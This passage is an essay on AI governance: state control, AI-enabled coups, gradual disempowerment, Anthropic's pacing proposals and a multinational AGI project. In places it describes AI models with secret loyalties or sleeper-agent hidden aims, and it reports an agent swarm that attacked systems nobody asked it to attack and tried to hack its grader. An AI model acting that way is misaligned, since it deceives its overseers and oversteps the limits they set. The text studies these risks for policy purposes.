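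Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast would see stagnation as an advantage, provided it affected every country. Thierer doesn't really address existential risk, and he thinks broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation can deal with people's concerns about AI. Still, AI safety research also advances by trial and error, and a single state project might commit early to a method that fails.

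Thierer argues that government control endangers speech, among other things, and the *Washington Examiner* piece suggests how this could happen without a censor. A model's designers must choose which sources it relies on and which values it reflects. In a state-built model, the party in power could give more weight to *The Wall Street Journal* than to *The New York Times*, or the reverse. The First Amendment generally prevents the US government from dictating the output of a private company's model. It gives much less protection when the government is choosing its own message, so owning a model would probably let officials do some of what they cannot legally order a company to do. If most people got their news from the government's model, they would also find it harder to vote that government out.

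### The people a ruler needs

Even a dictator depends on other people to serve as soldiers, run the ministries and do the work that pays for both, and any of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) calls people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history. For example, in the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than obey. A third official carried out the order, but public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned within a year.

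Refusal to cooperate can also wear down a regime that has the army's support. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview, Davidson recalls a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread that the officers couldn't get the cooperation they needed from the rest of society.

AI that could do all these people's jobs would remove the check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dictators have always needed a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but could do without one if they had AI that obeyed their commands. AI also dramatically reduces the cost and labor of mass surveillance, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), whose examples of AI that can serve authoritarian ends include some from American police departments as well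 as the Chinese state.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho extends the argument to the economy. Owners of capital have always needed workers, and countries have needed large populations to grow rich and win wars. If AI and robots ended that dependence, the elite would have little reason to keep funding public education or to support a basic income for people who lost their jobs. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, but he thinks people who ask only whether humans will control AI overlook the question of who will control those humans.

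*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not have to end in catastrophe. Anyone who predicts that it will has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. The argument from power does explain this, because those means depend on soldiers, officials, strikers and taxpayers, and AI would have taken over their work.

A ruler who replaced these people with AI would still depend on AI agents and the companies that provide them, even as the state's capacity grew, according to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026). *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) warns that rulers could also become prisoners of their own automated administration. Its example is Robodebt, an Australian system for recovering welfare payments, which treated its debt notices as correct and left poor people to prove otherwise. The cabinet did not feel the effects until the injustice grew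 large enough to force a royal commission. Complaints would have overwhelmed a bureaucracy of human clerks much sooner.

A ruler who relies on AI might gain obedience but lose information, which could make the regime more prone to sudden collapse. That wouldn't help its citizens while the regime lasted. A ruler who depends on three AI suppliers also has far fewer people to keep happy than one who depends on an army.

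### What would make a coup easier

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group or a single person illegitimately seizes power by relying on AI instead of human supporters. Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. They identify singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access as three risk factors.

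AI with a singular loyalty openly obeys one leader above everyone else. Such loyalty can arise without a plot. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, an army under pressure from a foreign rival hurries to buy robot soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both him and the law, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. Davidson and colleagues expect people to resist singular loyalties, and they don't think AI would be slavishly loyal by default. But leaders do have legitimate authority, and it is hard to specify what an AI should do when a court and a president disagree about the law.

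American law may not settle the matter either. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says the framers of the Constitution clearly meant to limit the president's control over the military. But they did not foresee a robot army, and he isn't confident that the text forbids one that answers only to the president.

An AI with a secret loyalty acts more like a spy, appearing to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think executives of AI companies are the most likely to create one, but officials or foreign governments could do so too. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide their aims until they can act on them. When Davidson and colleagues published their report in April 2025, such deception was crude and easy to discover, and it would have been very hard to put a secret loyalty into a leading model without anyone noticing.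 They fear this will change once AI does most of the work of building its successors, because fewer humans will be watching and one disloyal generation could make the next one disloyal too. Detection methods should also improve, but much will depend on whether outside auditors have AI nearly as good as that of the people they are checking.

Exclusive access matters because someone trying to seize power would struggle if their opponents had equally good AI. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow. Rising costs, faster progress or a government-led merger could reduce the number of developers, and security rules could limit the strongest models to a few people within each one. Even a short lead might then be decisive. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent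 rates, roughly the gap between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent story, and ChatGPT.

Access to AI has already narrowed somewhat for ordinary security reasons. Mythos 5 had a limited release, and officials get early access to new models. Neither arrangement comes close to giving one person sole use of superhuman AI, but a leader asking for that would cite the same reasons.

Davidson told AXRP that he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the number "very made up". He tried to justify it by supposing two necessary steps with a 40% chance each, which gives 16%, not 10%. He added that the total should perhaps be higher because a coup could come through a company or through the president. The estimate is too rough to use in any calculation, but it does show that he is about as worried about a coup as about AI itself taking over. He thinks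 China and Russia are in greater danger because their rulers have already removed most of the checks on their power.

### Losing influence without a coup

A state could also stop serving its citizens without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have looked after people partly because of elections, but perhaps even more because governments needed them. States that wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, investment in education under autocratic governments helped bring about democracy two generations later.

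AI would weaken this dependence in several ways at once. If AI did most of the work, the government would get most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, and educating citizens would no longer pay for itself. Automated police and soldiers would carry out orders that people might refuse, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew. Laws that AI drafted and interpreted might become too complicated for people to use without AI. Officials would have respectable reasons for each step, such as keeping up with foreign rivals or running services more cheaply, and for a while life might well improve.

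In the milder result, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably and still vote, but their votes hardly affect what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, people lose even basic freedoms to a state that regards them as an inconvenience or a threat.

The closest thing to evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less answerable to their people. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, relies on the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens have few political rights but generous public services. Norway has a great deal of oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that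 established institutions can survive when a government depends somewhat less on its citizens.

These cases are only mildly reassuring. The Norwegian government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and its army, and the Saudi monarchy spends money on its subjects partly to keep them quiet. A government with automated police would have less need to spend that money.

Sharing out the wealth that AI produces could deepen the problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state became everyone's main source of income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The tax that *Position* recommends has the same drawback. Its supporters want legislatures to pass it before governments lose their incentive to help people, but the more money it raised, the less governments would need to rely on taxing wages.

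It is less clear that any of this is a reason to bar governments from possessing transformative AI. The treasury would come to rely on AI profits even if private companies owned every model, and a police force can automate its work with rented software. A law barring governments from having the strongest models would not solve the tax problem. Limits on how far a government may replace its soldiers and officials would probably help more, whoever owned the AI.

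### Governments, or any sole holder?

The argument about coups has a similar difficulty, because it applies to anyone whose AI is much stronger than everybody else's. Davidson and colleagues name the leaders of AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to stage a coup. In their longest fictional example, the US government creates a single AI project in 2030, and the project's director turns on the president and takes power.

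Still, a president and a chief executive would face different obstacles. A company has exclusive access to its own models from the start, while a president would have to intervene heavily to get it. But a company would have to hide its plan from employees, auditors and the armed forces, possibly for years, and might never be sure it would work. A president could openly demand loyal AI and call it the normal chain of command. In the AXRP interview, Davidson sees considerations on both sides.

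History suggests that presidents are a greater danger than companies. Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, but elected leaders have dismantled democracy from within, as in Venezuela. Companies have seldom helped to overthrow governments, and Davidson's best-known example is the "banana republics", where a rich American fruit company operated in poor countries. But companies in the past needed other people's soldiers, so this record may be a poor guide to a future in which they can build their own with AI.

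Unlike a company, a government already has an army, a police force and the authority to make its own actions legal. A company with superhuman AI would still have to acquire these, but a state with a monopoly on the technology would have them all from the start. This is probably the best argument against government possession in particular. It also explains why a company would be nearly as dangerous if it held the only superhuman AI and supplied the army's robots. Davidson would prefer several regulated projects, though he thinks a carefully designed central one could be safer than the present arrangement.

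Some critics deny that governments are the main danger. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that the fear of AI in the hands of "bad state" actors distracts from companies such as Palantir, whose systems are spreading through government departments and weakening the control that law and citizens have over those departments. Carvalho expects the two dangers to merge, because he thinks security worries would turn the leading AI companies into public-private partnerships inside the security state. If he is right, it may no longer matter much whether a government or a company formally owns a model.

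### A government without it

Keeping AI from governments could fail to prevent tyranny if it left them helpless against whoever did have it. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) imagines a company that has used automated research to turn a short lead into a vast one. Police and soldiers would need that company's models for protection against other people's AI, and might have no other supplier. If the company had trained the models to put the chief executive's orders above the chain of command, the government would in effect be employing double agents everywhere. The company could also refuse to sell and quickly develop its own weapons.

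Governments have plenty of leverage over AI companies for now, because the companies need electricity, chips and bank accounts, and their executives can be imprisoned. US officials got Fable 5 taken off the market without owning a rival model. But Anthropic couldn't have used Fable 5 to resist even if it had wanted to. The same leverage would be much weaker against a company whose AI could defeat the army. Officials might also learn about such an AI too late, since companies use new models internally for months before releasing them.

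Cotra suggests two rules. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A third party would check both. She is less keen on trying to keep several companies level, because a tighter race leaves them less room for safety work. Linch, a commenter on her post, thinks it much more likely that the state would partly or fully nationalize the companies before any of them could overpower it.

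Her first rule would help a government resist a company, but only by making the government a customer for the strongest AI in existence, so it is incompatible with a complete ban on government acquisition. Davidson and colleagues also don't recommend that governments go without AI. They object to exclusive control, and they want governments to develop technical expertise and buy military AI from several suppliers.

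A foreign state with superhuman AI would be harder to deal with than a company, because domestic courts and regulators can't reach it. A country that had renounced such AI could turn to allies, sanctions or nuclear deterrence, but Cotra expects every army eventually to depend on AI for protection against other armies' AI. Davidson calls refusing to sell AI to autocracies a delaying tactic, since China will in time develop powerful AI and sell it to them. A government that gave up transformative AI alone would be less of a threat to its own citizens, but it might leave them more vulnerable to other governments.

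Most countries have no frontier AI company and will face this problem whatever they decide. Their safety may depend partly on how power is divided inside the leading country. Davidson thinks the United States is unlikely to dominate the rest of the world as long as its companies compete to sell abroad and its many political factions include people who believe in trade and democracy. A dictator in Washington could order the companies to charge foreigners extortionate prices, and customers with no other source of powerful AI would have to pay.

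## The case for private development under public rules

Some people would leave transformative AI in private hands but let the state inspect the companies' work and, if necessary, stop it. On a scale of government control that runs from buying access to a state monopoly, they would go no further than letting the government block a model.

The main attraction of private development under public rules is that it would divide power between the state, which would have the army and police, and a company, which would have the AI. If the company needs official permission to train a model, and officials need the company's cooperation to use one, anyone trying to seize power has to win over people on both sides. This protection disappears if the two sides work together, as Carvalho expects them to.

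Rules might also make accidents less likely. If inspectors could halve each company's risk in the earlier illustration of five developers, the total risk would fall from about 9.6% to about 4.9%, and a single government project would be an improvement only if its risk were lower than that. But nobody knows whether inspection would reduce the risk that much, and the total should also include the chance that officials abuse their power to inspect and block.

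### Slowing down without stopping

The most prominent plan of this kind in 2026 came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which would itself have to follow the rules. In June he wrote that Trump's order on frontier models should go further and require tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

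By September, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow down right away, and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Some agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

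He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would need government support to be legal, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

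Anthropic committed itself to the outside evaluators immediately. The other two steps depended on other people.

Amodei distinguishes this "pacing" from a pause. He thinks a pause made little sense when people first called for one in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Current models do deceive, cheat and hack, so an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. In November he still called a general pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are very large, and that AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

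The last of these reasons matters most. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that good choices can make the risks very small. Anthropic's strategy is to compete at the frontier and shame or tempt its rivals into copying its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that this also tempts them to race toward superintelligence, which is a bad trade if even the best company's practices fall far short of what is needed. Someone who agrees with him would probably want a ban, because no inspector can certify a model as safe if nobody knows how to make one safe.

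### Whether companies can police themselves

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf raised a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published days after the September essay. He accepts that Amodei means what he says and that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he thinks an industry cannot restrain itself when so much money is at stake, and he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale, which went ahead in November.

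Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that the government requires those supervisors, and that bankers listen to them because they could face enormous fines. An evaluator whom a company invites in can only write reports. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earns a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for one. If the industry's own funders pay the evaluators, they are hardly independent. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

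Anthropic's first embedded evaluators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The public has a strong interest in knowing this, and it is better to have the figure from METR than from Anthropic alone. But such reporting doesn't answer Karpf, because METR cannot make Anthropic act on a worrying finding.

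#### The White House accord

Trump preferred to let the companies regulate themselves. On September 29, 2026, he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

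1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

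The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, although it says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

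Only the outside auditor is independent of the company's staff and board. The other layers can find a problem, but they rely on executives and directors to act on it. Basu notes that on the day the accord was signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI's staff did roughly what the accord's internal layers would have them do, and their warnings had no effect. A regulator with the power to stop the work might have made a difference.

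Karpf does not think Congress has to start from scratch. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. That would help with products already on the market, but less with a model that escapes control inside a company, because a lawsuit might come too late.

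### What Amodei's November plan would let the government do

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, answered part of Karpf's objection by asking Congress for a law. It would rest on five principles, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, a newsletter by a former Goldman Sachs analyst, sets out most of the powers in detail:

- Risk assessments. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or to use one internally. They would disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with regulators or independent evaluators. This would give the government information but no veto.
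- Testing and audits. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, and it could also block a training run inside the company.
- Embedded evaluators. Outsiders with the access of employees would check that safety practices work as the company describes them. The law would require companies to admit these people, as banks must admit their supervisors.
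- A limit on AI building its successor. After finishing a new frontier model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one.
- Pacing. A qualified agency would block models that reached certain levels of capability without safety and security to match.

In September Amodei also considered a cap on the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap would only slow the company down.

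Parekh points out that the powers over testing and pacing together come close to requiring a license to train. An agency could stop a company from creating a model even if the model posed no imminent danger, which goes well beyond the Fable 5 restriction. These powers would also let officials act before the months of internal use that worry Cotra.

Pacing is also closer to a pause than it looks. If no company could show that its safeguards matched a certain level of capability, the agency would have to block every training run at that level until one could. American companies would then be under a pause of unknown length that nobody had voted for.

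#### How a waiting period limits the speed

The waiting period is probably the most original part of the plan. Suppose that without it, the first model takes six months to build, the second takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and each later model takes half as long as the one before. The total time would never exceed 12 months, so in theory the company would build infinitely many generations in a year. Limits on chips and experiments would stop the acceleration, but perhaps not before people had lost track of what the models were doing.

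With a 60-day wait, there can be only about six generations of models a year in which each helps build the next, however fast the work itself becomes. With a 90-day wait, there can be four. The wait does not limit how much each model improves on the last, and older models could keep working on the next one in the meantime. A company might also try to avoid the rule by claiming that its newest model was only a small update. The limit therefore rules out the most extreme acceleration, but testers would still have to deal with large jumps.

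Anthropic adopted a version of the rule for itself, but with a wait of only 14 days, which would allow up to 26 links a year. Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait might get longer. The company also postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, and was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work.

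Altman and Brockman published their own essay on the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people and for companies to prove their safeguards before each increase. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. But Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman named no waiting period, no means of enforcement and no role for the government.

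### Regulatory capture

Sacks rejected the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report. Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its biggest firms, gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, which may then serve mainly to keep out competitors. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had already called the alarm about AI a political ploy in September and suggested that a researcher's much-discussed resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated".

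Others besides Trump's advisers share this suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf thinks Amodei's September proposals all benefited Anthropic, which was then winning the race.

Amodei's own writing gives them some support. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work without developers losing their commercial advantage. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in the lead. A newcomer would also have to pay for the same assessments and audits out of less revenue, although any company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit.

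Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as capture. A company that wanted to protect itself would normally ask for one weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei, as Mowshowitz quotes him, instead wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says that obeying it should not protect a company from liability for harm. A wait of 60 to 90 days would also bind the company with the fastest-improving models first. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to keep Anthropic's lobbyists from drafting the details, but not to reject the idea.

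Sacks also objects that companies that want to slow down don't need Washington's permission (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). Any single company can slow down on its own, as Anthropic's delay shows. But Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that waited 90 days after every model could soon fall behind rivals that didn't. Anthropic waited only 14 days, though its own chief executive recommends at least 60, which is decent evidence of this pressure. Amodei concludes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

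An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei answers that export controls on chips can hold China back and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. This is plausible for a delay of a few months, but less so the longer the agency blocks new models.

### Building the capacity to regulate first

A more cautious version of the same view is that governments should prepare to regulate before deciding how much regulation they need. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) assume that transformative AI may well arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that governments will inevitably oversee a technology with such military importance, and that competent institutions take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid burdensome rules for now but quickly acquire expert staff, good information about AI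 development, and legal powers that they can use in many situations.

Winter and Bullock point to the poor record of rules that legislators wrote too early. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Waiting until the danger is obvious fails too, because officials would then have to improvise. Winter and Bullock compare the crash government project that Aschenbrenner predicts to cramming all night before an exam.

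"Radical" refers to the spending. Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on such preparation, even if there is a 95% chance of wasting it. A small chance of success can justify a lot of spending. Suppose a program has a 5% chance of lowering the risk of human extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point and otherwise does nothing. With 8 billion people alive, it would save 40,000 lives on average, which at $10 million per life would justify spending $400 billion. But this assumes that the program cannot do harm. If it had an equal chance of raising the risk by the same amount, for example by creating an agency that a would-be dictator could use, it would be worth nothing. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, and the possibility of harm seems a more serious limit than the cost.

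The other difficulty is deciding when preparation should end. Winter and Bullock point out that people are bad at reacting to exponential growth, citing epidemiologists who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 as less common than the flu. By that reasoning, officials with plenty of information and legal authority may still act too late. Winter and Bullock, writing in April, accepted that substantive rules could become necessary if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers had begun to appear. Amodei, writing in September, thought that point had more or less arrived, so their disagreement may be more about timing than principle.

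#### RAND's Freedom of Action strategy

RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government, reached a similar conclusion in its 2026 paper *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*. The paper recommends a strategy called "Freedom of Action", in which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open (summarized in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). The strategy aims to secure geopolitical advantage and to ensure that humanity survives and keeps control over its own future.

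The strategy has four parts. The first covers safety research, tools that preserve human control, and preparation for economic disruption. In the second, the government would monitor frontier AI and the computing power behind it at home and abroad, build regulatory expertise, and develop ways to verify international agreements. The third would overhaul national security institutions so that they can use AI and withstand it. The fourth would help citizens, firms and officials respond to a crisis, partly through emergency plans.

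RAND compares this with seven purer strategies. The United States could dominate AI and suppress its rivals, develop superintelligence jointly with a group that includes China, or rely on voluntary commitments, independent evaluation and preparation for accidents. It could seek a verified worldwide moratorium, or halt its own frontier work and use every means, including force, to stop foreign programs. If all else failed, it could build hardened settlements where some people might survive. The remaining strategy is to accelerate and trust markets to produce safety along the way. The choice depends on five things that nobody knows yet:

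| Uncertainty | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous to be worth it? | Buy time and build defenses | The case for moving faster grows |
| Can humans and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying AI looks better | Restrain AI or find other protection |
| Can countries cooperate on restraint? | Cooperative strategies become available | Restraint requires coercion |
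| Can one country gain and keep a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense | No country can dictate terms |
| Can controls suppress other AI programs? | Deterring rivals becomes possible | Rivals can press ahead regardless |

The table helps explain why people who agree that AI is dangerous recommend such different policies. Someone who answers yes on a decisive lead and no on cooperation will find a national project attractive, while someone with the reverse answers will prefer an agreement.

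Clark thinks the United States is following the acceleration strategy and spending far too little on safety. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he is not neutral, but the reliance on a voluntary accord fits his description.

However, governments cannot keep every option open. A worldwide moratorium probably gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, so a government that waits for more evidence may lose that option. Preparing for an option can also make it more tempting. Officials who have expert staff, detailed knowledge of every large computing cluster and an emergency plan for taking over a frontier company could carry out the plan in a week. Without that preparation, a takeover would take months and meet more resistance.

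### Control without a law

People who fear state power may therefore suspect that public rules will just lead slowly to public control. By late June 2026, AI executives who had backed Trump's promises of deregulation were calling his "ad hoc crackdown" worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*. The Fable 5 restriction was still in force then.

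Government control of AI companies can grow through informal requests, without a vote in Congress. A company agrees to a request because it needs export permits, government contracts and the goodwill of officials. Officials come to expect the same of its competitors, and next time they ask for more. Since no statute defines what officials may demand, a company that objects can't point to a clear limit, and a court has little to enforce.

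Amodei replies that a law would restrain officials as well as companies. He wants the government to block models only through a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. Congress could require the agency to publish its thresholds, explain its decisions within a fixed time and defend them in court. This is a good answer to improvised control, but officials would presumably ask for national security exemptions, and they would most want secrecy for the most important thresholds.

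A formal veto also gives the government strong leverage over companies. A president who could dismiss the head of the agency might let a company know that its next training run would be approved more easily if the army got the resulting model without conditions. With billions of dollars of chips sitting idle, the company would have a strong reason to agree. Courts can overturn a refusal that the evidence doesn't support, but they would rarely learn about a deal that both sides wanted to keep secret. Stricter state laws and private lawsuits, both of which Amodei wants to preserve, would give other people some power over the companies but little over a president.

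Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026. Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats were preparing a comprehensive AI bill, but it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Amodei's five principles all bind companies, so even if Congress adopted all of them, the limits on what officials may do with a model they have bought would still come from existing law and whatever conditions the company had negotiated into the contract.

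## The case for a project shared by several governments

Amodei's law would bind American companies but leave the American government to restrain itself. Some people would rather have other governments restrain it, by building transformative AI in a project that several countries jointly own and control. The idea goes back at least to the failed 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy. Its most detailed recent version comes from Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies how societies could handle very rapid AI progress.

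### Why the first AGI project might end up ruling the world

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. The argument runs as follows:

1. Assume that people can make AGI do what they intend. Whoever builds it first must decide whose intentions count. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the last word, and the board would then also control whatever systems the AGI goes on to build.
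2. The intelligence explosion turns AGI into superintelligence before anyone else catches up.
3. The project can now automate almost the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop them from building a superintelligence of their own.
4. What happens to everyone else is up to the project. It might give power back, for example by publishing the model weights, but nobody could make it do so.

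The project would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one. Forethought considers this a serious possibility but does not forecast it. Whether it happens depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how well the project can manage without outside suppliers. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because even if an AI designs a better chip, someone still has to make it, which takes time.

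A company would be the easiest to stop, because its own government has an army and can take the company over. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared the weights. A coalition would be the hardest to stop, because it would have more military power and fewer rivals, and it could include the whole chip supply chain. So Forethought favors the arrangement that it says outsiders would find hardest to keep in check, which makes sense only if a coalition would rule much better than the alternatives.

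### From one ruler to a hundred million

Forethought objects to leaving AGI to companies because nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for controlling political power. If the AGI obeys the chief executive, the result is probably a dictatorship. If it obeys the board, the chief executive might still outwit or ignore the directors. Even if the board kept control, the world would answer to the company's largest shareholders. Forethought also expects that a government would hastily take over any company that got close to AGI, without consulting its allies.

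A single democratic government is better, but it might turn autocratic. If several governments share control, the others can resist.

Forethought would nevertheless not give everyone a vote, because the United States would never agree to give up so much power, and pressing it to do so might lead it to develop transformative AI alone. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a shared project.

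Most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding autocracy. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people with a say multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought adds that even a global democracy would leave out most of the beings whose interests matter, because they have not been born yet.

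Counting in factors of ten is reasonable if the aim is to have many moral views among the rulers, because the hundred-millionth voter probably adds few new ones. It is much less reasonable if the aim is to protect people's interests, since a Nigerian without a vote gains little from diverse opinions among American voters. The method also supports a coalition less strongly than Forethought needs. By this measure, the United States alone, with about 340 million people, gets 86% of the way from one ruler to all of humanity, while the nine countries Forethought has in mind as founders, with about 760 million, get 90%. The case for a coalition therefore depends almost entirely on the protection it offers against one government abusing its power.

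Forethought argues that the chance of an accidental world government makes these features more desirable, but it states that it is not arguing they are best all things considered. It describes the work as unfinished and doesn't plan to take it further.

### Intelsat, and a treaty modelled on it

Forethought's favorite precedent is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells the history. In the early 1960s the United States had a large lead in these satellites and could have built the network alone. It wanted partners because it hoped to win over developing countries in its contest with the Soviet Union and needed other countries to build or permit the ground stations. Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962. Two years later the United States, several European nations, Canada,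 Japan and Australia signed interim agreements, and by 1969 the network covered the world.

The Americans began with 60.1% of the votes, and their share could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision required a further 12.5% from other members. The allies accepted American dominance in exchange for a promise of new negotiations. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%.

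Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, but Forethought would accept that in exchange for a lead long enough to allow pauses.

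Votes would follow ownership, and Forethought would divide the shares like this:

- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other eight founders together
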